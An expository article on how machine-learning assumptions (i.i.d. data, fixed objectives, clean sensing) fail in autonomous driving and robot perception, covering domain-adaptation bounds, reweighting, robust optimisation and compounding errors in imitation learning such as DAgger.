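# Gaps between machine-learning problem formulations and real-world deployment in autonomous driving and robot perception

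## The textbook learning problem and what it assumes

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its output agrees with the marks. Automated cars and many robots depend on such functions to interpret camera images, forecast how other road users will move and, in some designs, choose the steering and braking directly.

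Textbook machine-learning theory assumes that examples come from one unchanging source, that someone has already defined a good answer, and that the inputs are accurate. These assumptions do not hold on roads or in warehouses and kitchens, and companies that run driverless taxis have had to recall their software after failures in traffic. To judge how much each broken assumption matters, we need to state the textbook problem exactly.

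### Learning from labelled examples

A simplified pedestrian detector on a car receives one patch of a camera image at a time and outputs yes or no. A real detector also draws a box around each person. The patch is the input $x$, the right answer is the label $y$, and the detector is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into a guess $f(x)$. The theory adds a joint probability distribution $P(x,y)$ over patches and labels, which can be pictured as an enormous urn holding every patch the camera might record, each with its correct label attached. The engineers can't inspect the whole urn and have only a sample of $n$ pairs from it.

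A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the whole urn is the risk $R$, and the average over the sample is the empirical risk $\hat R$:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right],\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Engineers want a small $R$ but can compute only $\hat R$, so they train by searching a family of functions, now usually neural networks, for one that makes $\hat R$ small. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) splits $R$ into two terms, $R=\hat R+(R-\hat R)$. Optimisation reduces the first term. The second, the generalisation gap, measures how much worse the detector does on fresh patches than on its training patches.

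The training data cannot be used to measure that gap, because the search picked $f$ for doing well on those data. The standard remedy is to keep part of the sample out of training as a test set and score the finished detector on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. If a detector errs on 2 per cent of patches, a test on 10,000 independent patches measures that rate with a standard error of only about 0.14 percentage points. The calculation requires no knowledge of the network's internals or the shape of $P$.

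### Machines that act

A detector only gives answers. A car also moves, and its next camera image depends on where it has moved. The usual formal model for this situation is the partially observed decision process (in the literature a POMDP, for partially observable Markov decision process), for which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is the standard reference. At each moment $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$. The machine never receives the state itself, only an observation $o_t$, which arises with probability $p(o\mid s)$. A policy turns the observations so far into an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and a reward function pays out a number $r_t$. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

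$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The driving planner in *Vec-QMDP* (2026) includes the positions, speeds and headings of all road users in the state and treats their intentions as the uncertain part. Cameras do not show intentions. They also do not show road behind an obstruction, which *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) gives as another reason to model driving as partially observed. When a pedestrian steps behind a parked van, she is still in the state but no longer in the observation, so a policy that used only the latest image would have no reason to slow down. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, a policy under partial observation therefore has to use the history of observations and actions, typically through a network with some form of memory.

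Engineers build such machines in two main ways, one of which is to connect separate modules. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe a modular delivery drone in which perception works out where things are, prediction forecasts what other agents will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Cars follow the same pattern with more parts. The typical vehicle architecture in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, has eight vision components, including the pedestrian detector, and a further stage that fuses their outputs before planning begins.

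An end-to-end system replaces the chain of separate modules with a single network that turns sensor data into movement. *PerlAD* (2026), for example, takes images from cameras all around the car and outputs a planned path. With separate modules, engineers can test the detector alone against labelled images. An end-to-end network may have no intermediate output to label, in which case engineers can only evaluate the driving itself.

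A driving model can be evaluated open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop evaluation scores the model's outputs on recorded data, which doesn't change in response to those outputs. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's actions affect what it observes next. This requires a real vehicle or a simulator, which computes how the scene and sensor readings change in response to each action.

### The three assumptions

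Three assumptions hold this machinery up.

1. Independent and identically distributed data (the i.i.d. assumption): all examples, in training and in use, come independently from the same probability distribution. For a machine that acts, the counterpart is that the starting conditions, $p(o\mid s)$ and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ stay as they were in training.
2. A fixed and correct objective: the loss or reward is given in advance, does not change, and ranks outcomes as the people concerned would rank them.
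3. Clean sensing: what reaches the model is a faithful record of the world, or at worst contains the same kinds of error in use as in training.

Theorists adopted the i.i.d. assumption because drawing conclusions about future cases from past ones requires some link between them, and this link yields theorems most easily. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives an example, retelling an argument by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, two founders of learning theory, about the perceptron, a simple classifier from the 1950s. Suppose that a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, and that the algorithm cycles through $n+1$ examples, correcting itself after each mistake, until it makes none. If it corrected itself on $m$ of them, removing any of the others leaves the final rule unchanged, so the rule still classifies the removed example correctly. Now suppose the removed example is the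 one the detector will meet in use. Under the i.i.d. assumption, all $n+1$ examples are interchangeable, so the new one is no more likely than the rest to be among the $m$, and the chance of a mistake on it is at most the expected value of $m$ divided by $n+1$. The proof depends on this interchangeability, so the bound does not apply to a patch from a rainy night when the other patches come from sunny afternoons.

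Independence is doubtful even within the training data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call it "a rather strong assumption". They accept it for handwritten digits collected from many writers but reject it for drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes independence in a footnote as "typically not satisfied" in practice. Video from a car clearly violates it because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the 10,000 test patches above came from 100 short drives, and patches from the same drive were near duplicates, the effective sample size would be closer to 100 and the standard error closer to 1.4 percentage points, ten times the textbook figure.

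The second assumption exists because an optimiser needs a number to increase or decrease. Agreeing on a single number also lets researchers compare their models on benchmarks. Even the textbook problem often uses a substitute for the number of mistakes, because finding the rule with the fewest is computationally intractable in general, even for straight-line boundaries. Training instead minimises a smoother surrogate loss in the hope that mistakes fall with it. In driving, the score is even further from what people want. The reward in *HyPlan* (2025), a driving planner, favours reaching the destination quickly and heavily penalises collisions and near misses, while the reward in *Vec-QMDP* trades off safety, efficiency and comfort. People chose those weights, and the learning algorithm cannot determine whether they are right. A score used in place of what people actually want is called a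 proxy objective.

The assumption of clean sensing is harder to spot because the supervised problem takes the input $x$ as given. The theory tolerates a good deal of noise. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explicitly allow for wrong labels and overlapping classes. A blurred camera raises the lowest error rate that any detector could reach, but the theorems still hold if the camera is equally blurred in training and in use. Problems arise when the errors change, or when one part of a system treats another part's output as the truth.

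Many published formulations of driving do the latter. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the policy the true state and makes the next state a deterministic result of the action. *HyPlan* accounts for hidden road users but assumes "no sensing noise" for visible ones. Assuming perfect inputs is reasonable for studying planning, because any failure must then come from the planner. But it leaves open how the planner would perform with a real detector. Detectors have to handle distant figures, fog and low light, and they are trained on images in which human annotators sometimes missed boxes or drew them badly. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the reward depends on the observation because the true state is unavailable, so a sensor fault can also distort the reward.

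### What can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. The standard terms for kinds of shift come from factoring the joint distribution in two ways, $P(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and identifying which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. The usual example is a detector trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the appearance of each class does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector taken to a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same patch has a different right answer. This would happen if a developer decided to label people on electric scooters as pedestrians instead of vehicles.

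Papers use these terms differently. Sinha and colleagues apply "concept shift" to fundamental changes in how the data arise, while Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reserve it for cases where the labelling changes but the inputs do not, and count the arrival of a new class as label shift. Pure cases are also rare. For example, a new country with more pedestrians also brings different clothes and street furniture. Covariate shift can cause errors even though the correct answers for night images may not change, because a detector trained without night images has little from which to learn those answers.

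*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of a machine's interaction with its environment into five mechanisms, any of which can change alone: the starting state, the observation process $p(o\mid s)$, the way the hardware executes the policy, the dynamics $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the reward. A wet road changes the dynamics, because the same braking command gives a longer stopping distance. A dirty lens or a camera mounted at a new angle changes the observation process. Compressing a network to fit the car's computer changes how the hardware executes the policy.

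The two vocabularies can describe the same event. Sinha and colleagues mention worn actuators that make a drone's learned model of its own motion inaccurate. That model takes a state and a command as input and has the next state as its label, so the wear is a concept shift for it. The wear changes nothing for a pedestrian detector on the same drone.

Changes in the observation process can also go undetected. Wibowo and colleagues imagine a robot that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The robot still observes "left" 70 per cent of the time, so a monitor that checks only the observations can't detect the change until the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way. None of the earlier robustness studies they mapped had tested a change in the observation process or in policy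 execution.

This definition is narrower than the usual one because it requires a change in one of the five mechanisms. When a policy's own actions lead it into situations absent from its training data, that is a distribution shift under the usual definition but not under this one.

### The operational design domain and the National Academies' study

Developers limit their exposure to these problems by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, places, weather and other conditions in which they intend an automated driving system to work. A system might be restricted to freeways in daylight and good weather. The ODD describes intended use, and the training data may not cover it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images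 is inside it and may still be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model, meaning that the training distribution covers it poorly or not at all. The rare European sign is the more awkward case because the system is supposed to handle it. To stay inside the ODD, the system must also recognise when conditions fall outside it, and learned components that do this, such as a camera-based fog detector, make errors too.

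The National Academies' committee examined machine learning in automated vehicles, medical robots, power grids and similar systems as of the end of 2024. It concluded that traditional machine learning has assumed "a single, stationary distribution" over both the inputs and the dynamics of the system, and that the resulting algorithms and theory break down when that distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

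The committee traced the mismatch to three causes: training data that cover parts of the ODD thinly, training data that come from simulation, and a change in the mix of common and rare situations. The last matters because training minimises an average over scenes, and that average depends on the mix. Suppose a detector errs on 1 per cent of ordinary scenes and 30 per cent of rare ones. If rare scenes make up 1 per cent of the total, its overall error rate is about 1.3 per cent. If they rise to 10 per cent, the rate triples to 3.9 per cent, even though neither the detector nor any individual scene has changed.

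To show the size of the problem, the National Academies compared the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figure is measured per image on a benchmark, while the baseline applies to a complete system. A car has many frames, and often several kinds of sensor, with which to detect the same pedestrian. The committee allows for this in concluding that engineers have to reach the target for the whole system, with radar, lidar (ranging by laser), fault detection, or components that reliably report their uncertainty.

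For training, the committee proposed abandoning the single distribution. Developers would divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk, and engineer the data until the model reached the required accuracy in each one, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. A model could then no longer meet its target by doing well on average while failing in rare scenarios, but developers would still have to think of those scenarios. The National Academies acknowledge that the components meant to detect novel objects, or an exit from the operating domain, are valid only if the training data cover every important way the world can vary, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

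## What learning theory guarantees when the data change

Under the i.i.d. assumption, a test score comes with a guarantee. For a detector fixed before the test and scored on $n$ independent images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate $\hat R$ is far from the true rate $R$:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat R-R|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting $n=10{,}000$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t=0.0136$, so the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. This margin is wider than one based on the earlier standard error of 0.14 points because it holds for every error rate. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

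The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the test images. If a pedestrian detector errs on 1 per cent of day images and 20 per cent of night images, and 5 per cent of the developer's images come from night drives, its overall error is $0.95\times1+0.05\times20=1.95$ per cent. Suppose the company then extends its service into the evening, and the share of night images rises to 40 per cent. As with the rare scenes above, the new mix alone raises the error, here to $0.6\times1+0.4\times20=8.6$ per cent. A test that measured 1.95 per cent on the old mix would have given an interval from about 0.6 to 3.3 per cent, which is correct for that mix but does not contain the new error. More images from the old mix would only have narrowed the interval around the old error.

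### A bound on the error after a shift

Theorists call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the distribution in use the target, $T$. Carrying a model from one to the other is domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound on which much of the later work rests. For every detector $f$ in a family $H$,

$$R_T(f)\;\le\; R_S(f)+\tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

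$R_S(f)$ is the source error, 1.95 per cent in the example. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares the source and target inputs without using labels. Any two detectors in $H$ disagree with each other on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of detectors. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error, $R_S(g)+R_T(g)$, that any single detector $g$ in $H$ can achieve.

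The proof uses that best joint detector, $g$, as a stand-in for the missing target labels. If $f$ errs on a target image, either $g$ errs there too or $f$ and $g$ disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. Combining these facts gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the source error from labelled test images and the divergence from unlabelled ones. To estimate the divergence, the developer trains a classifier to tell source images from target images. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. In the example, the best such classifier labels every night image "target". It is wrong on 5 per cent of source images and 60 per cent of target images, so half the divergence is $1-0.05-0.60=0.35$. Finding the best classifier is computationally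 intractable for most useful classifier families, so developers use an approximation, which can underestimate the divergence. Developers cannot estimate $\lambda$ without target labels, so *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term".

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of images. Here it is 0.35, the rise in the share of night images. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses this distance in a simpler form of the bound, which needs no $\lambda$ when the right answers have not changed. This form puts the target error at no more than $1.95+35$, or about 37 per cent, while the actual target error is 8.6 per cent. The first theorem in Ben-David and colleagues' paper uses a scale twice as large for the distance, which would give a bound of 72 per cent.

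Their main bound uses the divergence instead of total variation because half the divergence is never larger than total variation and may be much smaller. But it is smaller only if the family is restricted. A large neural network can probably represent two detectors that agree on day images and disagree on every night image, which makes half the divergence 0.35 again. If the best joint detector errs on 1 per cent of day images and 5 per cent of night images, $\lambda$ adds another 3.8 points, bringing the bound to about 41 per cent.

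The slack arises because the divergence has to allow for the worst case. A detector that failed on every night image and no day image would get 35 points worse, but its source error would have been 5 per cent. Ours was 1.95 per cent, and the bound does not use that to rule out this case. The $\lambda$ term also adds slack. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) show in *Domain Adaptation* that when the family of models has only one member, the bound is three times the true error even if nothing has changed between source and target. They derive an alternative that avoids this tripling, though it also contains a term for how far the best source model and the best target model disagree.

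Estimating the divergence from finite samples makes the bound much looser. With $m$ unlabelled images from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add a term of roughly $4\sqrt{2d\ln(2m)/m}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce. For 10,000 images and $d=1{,}000$, which is tiny for a neural network, the term is about 5.6, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 260 million images from each distribution. The bound is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but much less useful for predicting an error rate. In experiments, accuracy on new test sets often follows accuracy on old ones quite closely, which the bound does not imply.

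### Reweighting the recorded images

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, there is a more direct method. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source image by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the source:

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_S\left[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\right],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

Each night image gets a weight of $0.40/0.05=8$ and each day image $0.60/0.95\approx0.63$. The weighted error is $0.95\times0.63\times1+0.05\times8\times20$, or 8.6 per cent, which is exactly the error on the new mix and requires no new labels. Developers can use the same weights in training to minimise error on the new mix instead of the old one.

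Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A standard measure of the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is about 2,800 for 10,000 images with these weights. Even that is too high here, because most of the errors fall on the 500 or so heavily weighted night images. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.28 points for 10,000 fresh images from the new mix.

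The example is also unusually easy, because the weights can be found by counting night images. Real shifts change lighting, road layout, clothing and camera angle at once, so the weights require a ratio of probability densities over whole images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that estimating this ratio in high dimensions is itself an out-of-distribution problem.

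Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the source data. Suppose that 2 per cent of target images show a flooded road and no source image does. The weight for flooded images would be 0.02 divided by zero, and there are no source images to apply it to. The weighted estimate therefore covers only the other 98 per cent of the target, and the omission cannot be detected from the estimate itself. If the detector fails on every flooded image, the estimated error rate is 2 percentage points too low.

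Zhao gives the general argument. Two worlds could have identical dry roads but opposite labels on flooded ones, because the upright shapes in the water are people wading in one world and reflections in the other. Both worlds produce the same source data, so a learner trained only on those data must return the same detector in both, and in at least one of the worlds that detector is wrong on at least half of the flooded images. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a similar result for statistical tests of systems that evolve over time. If two systems behave alike in every recorded condition but differ in unrecorded ones, a test that wrongly rejects one of them at most 5 per cent of the time also rejects the other at most 5 per cent of the time.

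A real detector trained on dry roads might work well in floods, because people in water still look like people. Its success would then depend on this similarity between flooded and dry scenes, which the dry-road data cannot establish.

### Adapting without target labels

Unlabelled images from the target are easy to collect, since a car can record them on its first drive in a new city. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that, in general, no algorithm can use them to avoid the terms in the bound. The paper examined three common assumptions: covariate shift (the right answer for each input stays the same), a small divergence, and a small $\lambda$. By the bound above, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough for adaptation to succeed. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough, whatever the algorithm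 and however much data it receives.

Their simplest example places the inputs on a line from 0 to 1. Source inputs sit at odd multiples of a small step and are all labelled 0, while target inputs sit at even multiples and are all labelled 1. Each detector in the family has one threshold and labels inputs below it 1 and those above it 0. The two sets interleave so finely that every interval holds nearly the same share of each, which makes the divergence tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both sets. Yet the best detector for the source errs on nearly the whole target. The general proof again uses two worlds that look identical to the learner but have opposite target labels. The learner's target errors in the two worlds add up to 100 per cent, so in at least one of them it has at least a 50 per cent chance of a target error of 50 per cent or more.

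The same paper gives two cases in which the learner receives exactly the same data, but reweighting corrects the detector in one and makes it wrong in the other. Both cases keep the line and the thresholds. The source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. Training on the source alone puts the threshold at 0.7, so the detector answers 0 for the whole target. If the target labels are 1, as in the source, this detector is always wrong on the target, and reweighting towards the target corrects it completely. If the target labels are 0, the unweighted detector is always right there and the reweighted one is always wrong.

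Learning without target labels can take billions of images even under very favourable conditions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), consider only two detectors, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, and assume that one of them is perfect on the target. A single labelled target image would show which one. They also assume covariate shift, zero divergence, and a source in which every target input is at least half as common as in the target. Without that one label, as the survey restates their theorem, the total number of source and target images must still be at least about the square root of the number of possible images. For black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take at least 3.8 billion images. So many are needed because the source may also contain images that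 never occur in the target and have the opposite label. The learner can separate the two groups only by finding images that appear in both samples, and these are rare. Assuming that similar images have similar labels helps, but the required number still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

Domain adaptation often works, but these theorems show that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that it will. They cover the worst case, and real conditions, such as streets at night, are not designed to make a detector fail.

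### Features that look alike in both domains

The bound motivated domain-adversarial training, which became popular. One part of a network turns each image into a list of internal features, and another part classifies those features. If the source and target features have the same distribution, the divergence between them is zero. Domain-adversarial training therefore adds a second network that learns to predict which domain the features came from, and it trains the part that produces the features to make them useful for the task while making their domain hard to predict.

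*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the features make the source and target inputs indistinguishable, yet the detector fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A detector that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. The features then shift source inputs up by 1 and target inputs down by 1. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, but label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. For every detector built on these features, the source and target errors add up to exactly 100 per cent, so a detector that is perfect on the source is wrong on the entire target. The bound still holds, because the features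 have raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. But $\lambda$ cannot be measured without target labels, so the developer would see only the two measurable terms falling to zero.

Trouble is unavoidable when the proportions of the classes differ. Say pedestrians appear in 10 per cent of source patches and 40 per cent of target patches. If the features have identical distributions, the detector must answer yes equally often in both domains, and its two error rates must therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general inequality that also covers partial alignment:

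$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2 .$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions, $Y$ the labels and $Z$ the features. The result applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For the pedestrian figures and perfect alignment, the bound is only 4.6 per cent, and the paper notes that it is not the tightest possible.

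They also trained a domain-adversarial network to transfer digit recognition between three image datasets with different proportions of each digit. In four such transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Some alignment therefore helped, but further alignment reduced target accuracy. This pattern fits the theorem, although the experiment does not isolate class proportions as the cause. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies another problem with alignment. Features that discard what distinguishes the domains can lose information that the target task needs more than the source task does, and this loss also cannot be detected without target labels.

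### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Guarantees are possible again if we limit how the target may differ from the source, for example by capping the ratio $w$. If the right answers are unchanged and no kind of image becomes more than 8 times as common, then no set of errors can become more than 8 times as common either, so the target error is at most $8\times1.95=15.6$ per cent. This bound is nearly double the true error of 8.6 per cent, but far better than 37 per cent.

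Distributionally robust optimisation puts a limit on the shift into training itself. Instead of the average error, the algorithm minimises the worst error over a set of distributions that the developer considers possible. In the group version, the set contains every mixture of some labelled groups, and the worst mixture is always the worst single group, so training solves

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f),$$

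where $g$ runs over the groups. For the original detector the guarantee is 20 per cent, whatever the share of night images. Compare a second detector that errs on 3 per cent of day images and 6 per cent of night images. Ordinary training on the old mix would reject it, since its average error is 3.15 per cent against 1.95. Group training would choose it, and on the new mix it errs on 4.2 per cent of images against 8.6.

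The guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups as recorded. If the night images come from lit streets and the car moves to unlit country roads, the 20 per cent figure no longer applies. Finer groups would help, but each would contain less data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 night images determine the night error to within about 6 percentage points. Splitting those images into 20 combinations of weather and lighting leaves 25 per group and widens the margin to 27 points.

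Another assumption is that some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment. Suppose that the shape of a figure correctly indicates a pedestrian 85 per cent of the time in every city, while zebra stripes in the image do so 95 per cent of the time in one training city and 90 per cent in another. Training to minimise average error favours the stripes, but they may be right only 40 per cent of the time in a third city, where people mostly cross elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, in the hope that this will also hold in new environments. A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in error between training environments.

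If the assumption holds and the environments vary in the right way, the shape feature carries over to the third city. But if the stripes had been 95 per cent reliable in both training cities, the data would not have shown that they were the unstable feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists other causes of failure, including too few environments and features that are invariant because they carry no information. It adds that in benchmark studies, data coverage and equal tuning effort can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

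### Checking the assumptions in advance

The serious objection to all of these guarantees is that a developer usually can't find out beforehand whether their assumptions hold. From unlabelled recordings, a developer can measure the share of night images and may be able to detect flooded roads, but can't tell whether the right answers or the error rates within a group have changed, or whether a stable feature will remain stable. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked that an assumption be mathematically precise, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and stated so that an expert in the application could judge whether it is true. Their impression was that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

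Some theorists have responded by building part of the checking into the algorithm. In the framework of *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), a learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and it may return no model. If it does return one, a bound on the target error must hold with high probability. It must almost always return a model when the two input distributions are identical. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some classes of neural network, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) strengthens the guarantee.

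This is progress on the part of the problem that unlabelled data can address, but the error guarantee for neural networks still depends on $\lambda$. The definition also does not require a learner to accept a harmless shift. A learner that rejected every increase in the share of night images could satisfy the definition and still be useless to a company planning an evening service.

Labels from the target are more useful than any of the results above. If the developer labels 1,000 images from the new mix and measures an error of 8.6 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate below about 13 per cent, which is tighter than every upper bound above and requires no assumption about the source. However, somebody has to drive there at night to collect the images, and the result holds only until the mix changes again. The images must also resemble what the system will meet when it is in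 control, which is doubtful if a human drove the recording car, because a model that steers influences which images come next.

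## Why small errors grow once a model acts on its own predictions

A policy that drives will meet different inputs from those it learned from, even if roads, cameras and pedestrians stay the same as in training. For example, imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of a human or other expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded observation as an input and the driver's action as its label, then minimises the average loss, as in training the pedestrian detector. The recordings mostly show the road from near the middle of the lane, where a competent driver keeps the car. When the policy steers, a small error may put the car 30 centimetres to the left, and the recordings may contain nothing like the next image the camera takes from there.

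When the learned policy replaces the expert, the distribution of states changes because it depends on who is driving, while $p(o\mid s)$ and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ in the decision process described earlier stay the same. Behaviour cloning minimises errors on the states that the expert visits, but performance on the road depends on the states that the policy visits. Successive observations are also not independent, since each action affects the next observation. Without an accurate model of the world, a developer can sample the states that the policy visits only by letting it drive.

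### From one wrong action to a quadratic cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of this mismatch can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own drives.

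Until its first wrong action, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has cost no more. The chance that it has made a wrong action by any given step is at most $\varepsilon T$, the sum of the chances at each step. After a wrong action the car may be anywhere, and the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Each of the $T$ steps therefore adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the expected cost. Writing $J$ for the total expected cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

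$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2 .$$

Take $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. The bound allows 1,000 lost steps, the whole drive. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a calculation that is closer to a typical run. If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and is lost for good after its first error, that error falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

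$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\approx 368 .$$

If the car instead recovers from every mistake immediately, the expected number of mistaken steps is $\varepsilon T=1$. Both policies would agree with the expert on 99.9 per cent of steps on recorded drives. The table also gives the expected number of lost steps for shorter drives.

| Steps $T$ | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Bound $\varepsilon T^2$ |
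|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the car can't recover from errors, doubling the length of a short drive nearly quadruples the loss. Real driving lies between the two columns, because a car can recover from drifting within its lane but not from ending up in a ditch.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that collects training data from the states the policy itself reaches.

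1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
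5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The benefit depends on how costly a single mistake is. Suppose the policy now errs at rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that it visits itself, and that one wrong action, with the expert in control from then on, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\varepsilon .$$

The proof starts with a drive in which the expert takes every step, then replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time, beginning with the first. The expert still takes all later steps, so each replacement adds at most $u$ times the chance of a wrong action at that step to the expected cost, and there are $T$ replacements. If the expert could undo any mistake within about five steps, $u$ would be about 5, and so would the bound on the extra cost in the example. If a mistake can put the car in a ditch, $u$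 may be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

DAgger's guarantee of a small $\varepsilon$ also holds only if the family of models contains a policy that does well on all the states collected and the number of rounds is roughly $uT$, which would mean thousands of rounds in this example.

In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track the kart can fall off. Adding more laps driven by a human did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly alike and included no examples of recovery. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., a cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. Policies trained with DAgger learned to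 get free because their training data included these situations from their own failed runs.

DAgger needs an expert to label the states that an imperfect policy reaches. Collecting those states on a public road means letting the policy make mistakes in traffic. The expert's corrections can also be poor. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), when control keeps switching between policy and expert, the system oscillates and people find it hard to respond sensibly. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

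### When longer tasks need not cost more

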